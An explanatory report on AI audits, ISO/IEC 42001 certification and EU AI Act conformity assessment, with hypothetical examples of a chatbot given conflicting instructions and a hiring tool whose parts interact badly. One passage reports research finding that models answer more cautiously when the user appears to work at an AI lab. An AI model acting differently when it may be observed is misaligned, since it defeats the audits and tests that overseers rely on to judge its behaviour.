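# Mandatory Third-Party Audits and Voluntary Certification as Safeguards for AI Systems

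## What audits and certificates check, and how to test whether they would have helped

An audit checks an organisation, product or process against requirements written beforehand. Outside auditors have long examined company accounts and data security, and legislators and AI companies are now extending the practice to AI. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). On 29 September the White House released an accord that calls on AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, welcomes the accord but objects that it leaves open who may do the assessing and what independence requires. Some companies buy a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary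 international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

Whether audits and certificates change what operators do is an open question. An operator is an organisation that runs an AI system, including a developer that uses its own model internally. The two habits that matter most here are monitoring a system continuously once it is running and finding conflicts within it before deployment.

### The vocabulary of checking

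Most of the terms come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. ISO (2026), in its guidelines for auditors, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the audit criteria. A criterion is a requirement that the auditor compares the evidence with, such as a clause in a law or a company's own policy. The scope is the set of sites, departments, activities and dates that the audit covers. A finding records whether the evidence shows that the organisation meets a criterion.

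Conformity assessment is the broader term. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and includes testing, inspection and certification among its forms. EU product law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure that shows a product or system meets legal requirements. Either the maker or an outside body may carry out this procedure. If an EU state has designated an outside body to do so, that body is called a notified body.

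Certification is written confirmation from an independent body that a product, service or management system meets a standard. The firm that does the audit and issues the certificate is called a certification body. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Accreditation is a national body's formal recognition that a certification body is competent. ISO advises buyers to look for accreditation but notes that it is not compulsory, so a certificate can come from a firm that nobody has checked. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California moved towards its own system for AI in September 2026, with laws that set up a state registry of AI auditors.

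An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation's management-system procedures meet the standard, not that a particular product is safe.

Different parties can also carry out the same check. A bakery that inspects its own ovens carries out a first-party check, even if it hires a consultant to inspect them under its direction. A supermarket that inspects the bakery before stocking its bread carries out a second-party check, because it has a customer's interest in the result. If an independent firm with no such interest inspects the ovens, the check is third-party.

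Sources disagree on the boundary between second and third parties. ISO/IEC's vocabulary gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties, while ISO's auditing guidelines place government agencies among third parties. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 assurance professionals and experts, calls an auditor second-party if it has a contract with the company it assesses and third-party only if it has none. By that definition, most certificates would count as second-party, and so would the Illinois audit, since the developer must hire the auditor. From here on, this report uses "third-party audit" more loosely to mean that a body independent of the organisation examines it against stated criteria and reports a finding. The concern behind the stricter definition still applies, because it arises from the auditee-pays model,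 in which the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor.

### Who requires the check, and what the checker examines

Mandatory audits and voluntary certification overlap, though debates about AI oversight often contrast them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also rests on an outside audit. ISO/IEC's requirements for the firms that issue these certificates (2025) classify their work as third-party conformity assessment. A table in ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) puts certification audits and statutory audits in the same third-party column. Certificates aren't always voluntary, because in some industries a law or a contract requires one. Legal mandates don't always require an outside assessor, either. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems do their own assessments.

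Both mandatory and voluntary checks can examine a company's procedures, its claims or its system's behaviour. Suppose a company states publicly that a person reviews every alarm its AI system raises. An auditor of procedures asks for the written rule and the duty roster. An auditor of claims looks for evidence that the statement is true, perhaps by tracing last month's alarms to the people who handled them. A tester sets off an alarm and waits to see whether anyone responds.

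Researchers classify audits in several ways. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) separates a narrow conception of AI audits from a broad one, which concerns the governance of the organisations that design and deploy AI. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate new facts from assessors who analyse evidence that a company already holds. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has done both. It generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed existing evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on sabotage risk. Buck suspects that the two jobs need very different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. Some outside assessors do little checking. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessors who add to a developer's own capacity during intensive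 testing and who design specialised tests more than they evaluate safety claims.

| Instrument | Who decides that a check happens | Who does the checking | What the checker mainly examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company | An outside certification body | Procedures for managing AI |
| Illinois audit | State law, from 2028 | An outside auditor | Compliance with the state's AI safety act: procedures and claims |
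| EU conformity assessment | EU law, for high-risk systems | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Procedures and technical documentation |
| New York City bias audit | City law | An independent auditor | Behaviour: how a hiring tool's results differ by sex and race |
| Voluntary outside evaluation | The company, or an evaluator acting alone | Outside researchers or a government institute | Behaviour, sometimes claims |

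One argument for mandates is that they cover companies that would never volunteer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still depend on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. A law can set the same scope, criteria and dates for everyone. Some developers want such a law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require third-party reviews.

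Voluntary certification can begin before legislators agree on rules, and a company that wants to improve may show an assessor more than one that fears a penalty. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) favours ongoing, potentially voluntary assurance for a similar reason, and contrasts it with occasional inspections prompted by a failure or outside scrutiny. Desai warns that a process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps across the market.

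### Continuous monitoring and conflict

Continuous monitoring is ongoing observation of a running system, with someone responsible for acting on what it shows. For example, a cold store is continuously monitored if a thermometer sends a reading every minute to a night manager who must move the stock when the temperature rises, but not if the readings go to a file nobody opens.

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary for certification, surveillance means repeating the assessment at intervals to keep the certificate valid, rather than monitoring the system continuously. Desai describes a new American scheme that pairs an established type of audit of company controls with technical tests of AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. That is frequent for an audit but still leaves about three months between tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence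 an audit can give, recommends automating audit procedures where feasible so that they can run continuously as systems change. Without continuous auditing, an auditor can still check that the operator has monitoring and that a named person responds to it.

A conflict is a clash between a system's objectives, instructions, safeguards or components that can make the system fail when they operate together. This is different from an auditor's conflict of interest. For example, suppose a shop's fire alarm unlocks every door and its burglar alarm locks them. Each alarm passes its own test, but if a fire starts while the burglar alarm is on, the doors may stay locked.

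Finding a conflict between the parts of an AI system requires examining them together, and few AI audits do this under formal conditions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews research on audits of whole AI systems. Most of the audits it covers had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Many used existing evaluation tools to gather evidence about single components, and testing components separately can miss conflicts between them.

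### Five questions to ask of a failure

One way to judge these instruments is to take a known failure and ask whether the instrument would have prevented it. Five questions make the exercise stricter:

1. Did the instrument's scope reach the activity that failed?
2. Did its criterion demand the missing check?
3. Would the check have come before the harm?
4. Would a competent auditor have found the gap?
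5. Would the operator have had to act on the finding?

An audit or certificate helps only if the answer to all five questions is yes. If each yes were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

Scope comes first because auditors cannot report on activities they don't examine. In Desai's example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Similarly, a certificate that covers a company's commercial products may leave out its internal experiments.

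An audit's criteria can be inadequate even when its scope is wide. Auditors compare evidence with requirements set before the audit begins, so a hazard that no requirement covers may produce no finding. A very specific requirement is easy to enforce but easily becomes outdated. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) judges that New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A general requirement, such as a duty to manage risks, has the opposite problem. Readers may disagree about whether it demands the missing check, which leaves the second question without a definite answer.

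Whether an audit would come in time to help depends on the audit schedule and how often the system changes. An operator can change an AI system's instructions in an afternoon, but an auditor who comes once a year examines the version running at the time and records of earlier versions.

The question about a competent auditor is the hardest to answer because nobody has settled what competence in AI auditing is. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. There is also some reason to doubt that models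 behave the same way under test as in use. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, giving more cautious answers to users who appear to be employees of AI labs, though the effects were small on average. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that the debate over access to models has neglected how much data and computing power an auditor needs.

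It also matters whether anyone has a duty to act on an assessor's findings. Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessments assume that institutions will somehow reduce the risks an assessor detects. People differ widely on what would make institutions do this. A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and a regulator may be able to impose a penalty. A voluntary evaluator can often do no more than publicize its findings. This is one reason why more than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

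### Why hindsight is weak evidence

Anyone who studies an accident afterwards already knows which part failed. This makes a vague duty to manage risks seem to require the exact check that was missing, and makes one gap among hundreds seem like the first thing any auditor would have noticed. Reviewers can partly correct for this by considering only the documents and access an auditor would have had the day before the accident, and asking what else would have seemed just as urgent.

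This problem affects some of the five answers less than others. Scope and dates are usually documented, so a "no" on either is fairly reliable, although a company that expects an audit can change its conduct before any auditor arrives. A "yes" on whether a competent auditor would have found the gap is less reliable, because it is a guess about an audit that never took place.

Failures are also more likely to be studied than successes. If an auditor makes the shop rewire its doors and a later fire harms no one, there is no accident to investigate and probably no record that the audit mattered. A handful of failures can therefore expose a gap in an instrument, but can't show how often it succeeds. They also leave out the cost of compliance, since a criterion strict enough to catch one operator's fault would have applied to every other operator, including those without the fault. To measure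 the effect of audits, researchers have to compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones.

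## ISO/IEC 42001: a voluntary certificate for how AI is managed

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for running an "AI management system", in December 2023. Such a system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to decide how to build or use AI and to track the results. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard, whatever its size, and can hire a certification body to confirm that it complies.

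### The clauses, the controls and the Statement of Applicability

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clauses 4 to 6, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), require an organisation to work out its role (such as developer, provider or customer) and set the boundary of its management system. Its top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then decide which risks it will accept, assess the risks of its AI and choose how to treat them. Clauses 7 to 10 appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans, clause 9 to measure and review the results, and clause 10 to correct what goes wrong.

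Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or modify a risk. They fall into nine groups, covering areas such as policies, data and suppliers. Most are a single sentence long. For example, one requires a process for people to report concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system.

An organisation must meet every clause of the standard, but it can leave out controls. After assessing its risks, it lists the controls it needs, checks them against Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing, and adds its own where the annex falls short. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it includes and excludes. It may exclude a control, for all its AI systems or for just one, because its own risk assessment finds the control unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. Managers approve the risk treatment plan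 and accept the remaining risk.

This makes the risk assessment very important, because underestimating a risk can justify dropping the control that would have exposed that risk. The company writes the first version of the assessment, and an auditor can then challenge its reasoning.

Most of the engineering detail is in Annex B, which offers guidance on every control. A company doesn't have to follow this guidance, or even record whether it does. According to a lecture in the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, the controls on an AI system's life cycle set requirements for the process but leave many details undefined.

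### What the main requirements demand and leave open

The organisation must define a process for assessing how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It documents the result, considers it in its risk assessment, and repeats the impact assessment at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change. The guidance suggests recording predictable failures and measures to reduce them. But the organisation chooses the interval, the assessor and what counts as "significant", and it decides whether anyone outside sees the result.

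**Verification and validation** are the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The control requires the organisation to define and document these checks and specify criteria for using them, but it doesn't prescribe any test or pass mark. Annex B recommends a plan to evaluate both the components and the whole system, which can reveal conflicts between parts. It also recommends setting acceptable error rates. If the system misses the organisation's criteria, the guidance is to reconsider the intended use or "manage the deficiencies", so a failed test doesn't necessarily stop a launch. A separate control requires the organisation to make sure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment, but the organisation decides what those are.

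**Operation and monitoring.** Clause 9 requires the organisation to determine what it will monitor, how and when, and when it will analyse the results. A control in Annex A adds that ongoing operation should at minimum include system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. ISO uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so this minimum is only recommended. The standard defines monitoring as determining the status of a system, process or activity, so a monthly check would qualify even though it is far from continuous.

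The guidance on monitoring is better than the requirement alone. It warns that a system's performance can change even if nobody retrains it, because the data it processes in use can become different from its training data. It also advises organisations to identify how their metrics depend on one another. It doesn't give companies a settled method for handling drift, but they won't find one elsewhere either. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep performance consistent when a developer retrains a model or changes the underlying technology.

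The organisation decides at which stages of an AI system's life cycle to keep event logs, but it must at least keep them while the system is in use. Annex B suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system handled and any outputs outside the intended range. How long the organisation keeps the logs depends on the system's intended use and its own data policy. The control doesn't require anyone to read the logs, although the guidance on technical documentation suggests writing down how staff prioritise and review them. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a separate draft standard, covers some of what the control omits, including which events should trigger an entry.

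ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to carry out internal audits at planned intervals, checking its AI management system against both the standard and its own rules. It must choose auditors who can be objective, and it must report the results to the relevant managers. Top management must then review the whole system at planned intervals, looking at trends in monitoring results, audit results and past failures. The standard sets no maximum interval for the audits or the reviews.

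**Corrective action.** Clause 10, one of the stricter parts of the standard, requires an organisation that finds a nonconformity (an unmet requirement) to correct it and deal with the consequences. The organisation must also look for the cause, determine whether similar problems exist elsewhere, review whether the fix worked, and keep records of the problem and the result. These duties apply only if someone recognises the problem as a nonconformity, and a strange answer from an AI system may not count as one if nobody has decided what a good answer is.

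The standard is this flexible because it has to suit a hospital, an advertising agency and a developer of large models, and a fixed error rate or test schedule would be wrong for most of them. As a result, two companies can hold the same certificate even if one monitors its AI systems much more than the other.

### How an organisation gets the certificate and keeps it

The organisation first chooses the scope, which can be narrow. The AIQI Consortium notes that a single department can count as the "organisation". It adds that a newly formed company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show evidence of suitable procedures, policies and governance. The auditor would then have few operating records to examine.

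The certification body then works out how long the audit should take. NSAI, which is both Ireland's national standards authority and a certification body, sets a base time from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle. It raises or lowers that time by percentages that reflect the complexity of the systems, the sensitivity of their uses, regulation in the sector and reliance on outside suppliers. A small team that runs a powerful system therefore starts with a low base time, and any extra time the system warrants has to come from the adjustments.

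Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the audit from the auditor's side. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, the assurance firm that Desai heads.

1. In stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, the auditor reviews policies and other documents to judge whether the organisation is ready for the full audit.
2. Stage 2 takes about one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the management system and its controls work in practice.
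3. If the organisation has properly dealt with any nonconformities, the certification body issues a certificate that lasts three years.
4. After 12 months, and again after 24, auditors return for a shorter surveillance audit. They concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and look at only a sample of the Annex A controls.
5. To keep the certificate beyond the third year, the organisation goes through a full audit again.

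Two further standards govern the certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifying any management system, including the three-year cycle. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules specific to AI. Its contents, as listed by ISO (2025), include a compulsory annex on audit time and provisions for examining only a sample of an organisation's sites.

The AI-specific rules are fairly strict about independence. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a certification body may not advise its certification clients on managing AI or risk, recommend specific solutions, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. However, the client still chooses and pays the certification body. *Can AI be Auditable?* includes fair selection and rotation of audit firms among the conditions for independent AI audits that are still lacking.

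The same standard sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and spent at least one year on work involving AI. Each must also have 24 hours of relevant training and some recent auditing experience. The team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the responsible part of the management system. Through 2027, a team leader can meet the experience requirement with three information-security audits instead of three AI audits. These requirements are well below Chiodo's standard of an expert for every role on the development team.

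Clients can also hold material back. Before the audit, the certification body asks the client whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. It then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access.

The certificate is short. Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, holds one that covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. It refers to version 2 of the company's Statement of Applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, the certification body made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. As ISO/IEC 42006 requires, the certificate states that it does not authorise product labelling. A customer who wants to know which controls the company left out would have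 to ask for the Statement of Applicability.

### A chatbot with two instructions

Suppose an online lamp shop runs a customer-service chatbot. The head of customer service has told it to resolve every complaint, and the finance department has told it never to promise a refund. The chatbot can follow both instructions for most complaints, by tracking a parcel or sending a missing screw. But some customers have a broken lamp that the shop no longer stocks, and only a refund will satisfy them. The chatbot can leave the complaint unresolved, promise the refund anyway, or look for wording that seems to satisfy both instructions, such as "we'll make sure you aren't out of pocket".

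The shop has a full set of ISO/IEC 42001 records. Several of them could reveal the conflict.

| Record | What the shop's version contains | What would reveal the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | The two instructions, in separate documents from separate departments | Someone reads them together and asks what happens when only a refund will do |
| Impact assessment | Wrong delivery dates, rude replies, leaks of addresses | The assessor works through the case of a customer with a broken lamp |
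| Test results | 300 ordinary complaints resolved; 300 requests for a refund promise refused | A test combines the two, with a complaint that needs a refund |
| Monitoring report | 96% of chats closed; the word "refund" absent from the chatbot's promises | Staff check how many customers come back within a week |
| Event logs | Complete transcripts | Someone reads the chats about damaged, discontinued lamps |
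| Corrective-action file | One complaint about a promised "credit", closed after staff banned the word | Staff ask why the chatbot made the promise and search for similar chats |

In stage 1, the auditors find an AI policy, a risk assessment and a Statement of Applicability that includes every life-cycle control. In stage 2, they interview the chatbot's owner, who explains the test plan and shows that the chatbot passed. They see that logging is on and that a manager has signed the monitoring report every month. They check a few items in the corrective-action file and find that staff closed each one on time. The shop's written procedures meet the standard and it has followed them, so it gets its certificate without anyone lying or noticing the conflict.

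The auditors could have missed the chatbot if the shop also uses AI to set prices and forecast demand, because the records they sampled may have come mostly from those systems. Or the finance department might have added its instruction in the month after the audit. The shop would then have to reassess the risk only if it considered the change significant, and an auditor might not look again for eleven months.

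A sharp auditor might still read the two instructions together and ask the obvious question, but could record a nonconformity only if the shop had failed to meet a requirement. If the shop's own test plan promised to evaluate the whole system in realistic cases, the missing test would breach it. If the plan promised only the two separate tests, the auditor would have a much weaker basis for a finding. The auditor could argue that the risk assessment was inadequate, or mention an opportunity for improvement, which the shop is free to ignore. A company that writes a more ambitious plan can therefore be held to more requirements.

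The standard did not prevent the failure, but the records kept under it would help a good deal with the repair. When a customer eventually complains to the press, the shop can find the transcripts, identify who was responsible for the chatbot and learn within a day how many others received the same promise, none of which it could do without logs.

### Who holds the certificate, and why they want it

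Nobody publishes an official worldwide count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but the best available estimate is a few hundred. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 in mid-2026. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put it at fewer than 500 early that year. Both figures are rough. Such compilations can miss companies that never announced their certificates, and ISMS.online uses the small number to argue that customers should act quickly to gain an advantage. The certification body BSI (2026) also wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had the certificate.

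By comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for information security, roughly 200 or more for every AI certificate, and nearly 1.5 million for quality management.

CEPA, a policy research centre, lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders, and notes that large technology companies have certified parts of their AI operations. AWS's November 2024 certificate, for instance, covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe.

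Firms seek the certificate in large part because of their customers. Corporate buyers send suppliers long questionnaires about AI risk, and a supplier can answer many of the questions with a certificate. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* promotes the certificate as something to present in tenders. Some buyers insist on it. Sigman reports that Microsoft's supplier programme requires the certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, which would have to give up Microsoft as a customer to go without it.

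Companies also give internal reasons. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave the company structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. Kareem Sadek of KPMG, whose Canadian firm obtained the certificate, says boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI (KPMG, 2026). Sadek adds that the experience will help KPMG advise clients with the same questions, so the certificate also helps its consulting business. Some companies hope for a head start on regulation, though the standard does not bring a legal presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

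These motives affect what a company will pay for. If buyers check only that a certificate exists, suppliers have a reason to choose the narrowest scope and the easiest auditor those buyers will accept. Suppliers have a reason to do better when buyers read the scope and the Statement of Applicability and ask for test results.

### How far to trust the certificate itself

The quality of a certificate depends on the body that issues it. To become accredited, a certification body must let an accreditation organisation watch it perform an audit and inspect its methods and the competence of its teams. The accreditation organisation repeats these checks every year. Unaccredited bodies don't undergo them. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final standard was published, which left buyers confused about what counted as a real certificate.

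Proper oversight of certification bodies also arrived late. Companies were already getting certificates in 2024, but ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the auditors, did not appear until July 2025. The United Kingdom's accreditation service accredited its first certification body for AI management, BSI, about two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. BSI also has Dutch and American accreditation. The first certificates issued before ISO/IEC 42006 will only now be coming up for renewal, so there is little record of how auditors apply the newer rules over a full certification cycle.

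Accreditation can't guarantee that the evidence is honest, and a dispute over security certificates, a neighbouring market, illustrates the risk. In March 2026, *Delve*, by the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), accused the start-up Delve of faking its customers' compliance. Delve sells software meant to speed up ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports, in which an American accounting firm examines a company's controls. DeepDelver, who claims to work for a former or current customer, alleges that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and passed the reports to firms that simply approved them.

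Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations, calling them "falsified" and "AI-generated", and that Lovable, an AI company DeepDelver names as a Delve customer, denied being one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the charges as unproven and warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. The charges concern security, not ISO/IEC 42001, and do not show that any AI certificate is false.

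Although the case is only an allegation, it illustrates a weakness that AI certificates share. Much of the evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 certification also consists of policies, risk registers and meeting minutes, which software can produce from a template in seconds. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. An auditor who reads only the documents would have trouble telling such a company from a diligent one. Auditors could tell them apart more easily by interviewing staff, pulling unannounced samples from live logs and comparing the wording of different clients' records.

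### Paperwork, or a habit of checking?

Critics charge that the certificate rewards companies for documents rather than safe systems, and much in the standard supports this criticism. A company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and can leave out controls, and an auditor mainly checks whether it has followed its own plan. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) stresses that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prescribe a technical architecture or assign security levels to a system's components. To address this gap, it proposes leaving the audit result unchanged and adding a separate diagnosis of the system's technical assurance to each finding.

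Defenders reply that good intentions in a company tend to fade unless someone has a duty to act on them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) applies this argument to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a company builds red-teaming into its management system, with procedures, metrics and follow-up, the work can continue through changes of staff, suppliers and products. Otherwise it may depend on one enthusiastic employee. The certification body DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* similarly presents managing processes as a foundation for assuring products. DNV earns money from certificates, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

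The two sides are partly talking about different companies. A company with no log, owner or review schedule for its chatbot would gain all three, which continuous monitoring requires. A large AI developer probably had them already and would gain less from a standard that leaves the difficult technical decisions to the developer. Even a clean audit is hard to interpret. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, which could reflect either an excellent management system or a superficial audit.

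The certificate is even less useful for finding conflicts before deployment. The most relevant advice, on testing whole systems and on metrics that depend on one another, is in Annex B, which is optional guidance. A buyer could ask a supplier to commit to those parts of Annex B in its test plan, which would give the auditor a criterion to apply. Under such a plan, the lamp shop would have had to test its chatbot on a customer who wanted a refund.

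## The EU AI Act: required monitoring, mostly checked by the provider itself

The EU's AI Act legally requires much of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to a company's own plan. The Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places most of its duties on providers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system at work, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool.

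The Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, but only some must have an outside body check their work. Some systems count as high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The rest are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products.

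### What every high-risk provider must do

**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. It must also update the analysis throughout the system's life, using its monitoring data. The provider still picks the thresholds, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but it must test the system even if it judges testing unnecessary in its own risk assessment.

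Article 17 requires the provider to have written quality management procedures on 13 matters, including design control, data management, incident reporting, the accountability of managers and staff, and testing before, during and after development.

**Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** According to the text in Springlex's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risk, but the Act doesn't specify how often the provider must do it. The Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary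 template, due by 2 September 2027.

Deployers also have monitoring duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they suspect a serious risk, they must suspend use and alert the provider.

The Act doesn't explicitly require a search for conflicts, but two provisions come close. Article 9 requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements interact when applied together, and Article 72 extends monitoring to interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". A careful provider would take these as reasons to test the whole system, though a less careful one could probably defend a narrower reading.

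### Who checks the provider's work

Before sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment under Article 43. There are two main procedures.

Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

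Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand more evidence, see the training data where relevant, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only after other ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically.

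| System | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring, education, credit and the other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or their official substitutes | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

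When the Annex VII procedure applies to a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body. A substantial modification to any high-risk system triggers a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance for a system that keeps learning. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, but it has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

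The route in the last row of the table relies on older product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this produces a risk classification that neglects risks specific to AI. A product's route depends largely on how dangerous legislators thought it was before it contained AI. The Omnibus strengthened the product-law route in one respect, by requiring the assessment to include the provider's quality management system, with periodic audits afterwards.

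### The presumption of conformity and EN 18286

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the finished standard and, if it approves, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a **presumption of conformity**, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, a toymaker that follows the harmonised standard on small parts doesn't have to devise its own way to prove that its toys aren't a choking hazard.

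ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption because the Commission hasn't published a reference to it under the Act. The standard also differs in substance from Article 17, which requires a fixed set of procedures to keep particular products within the law.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, wrote EN 18286 to fit Article 17. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. A draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to their members for comment in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the final standard at the end of July, the first to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it gained legal effect only on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision on the standard appeared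 in the Official Journal.

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard published so far. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, not how accurate or robust its product has to be, so it isn't enough to let providers of biometric systems assess themselves. Self-assessment requires standards, or their official substitutes, for the product requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Until those exist, a biometric provider needs a notified body.

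The people who write these standards will decide much of what the Act means in practice, and the process is fairly closed. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about it in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

### A hiring tool that its maker assesses

Suppose a firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. To prevent age discrimination, one component hides every date more than 15 years old. Another adds up years of experience and counts a job without dates as zero years. Each component works as its designers intended, but together they give older applicants no credit for their early jobs, which lowers their ranking.

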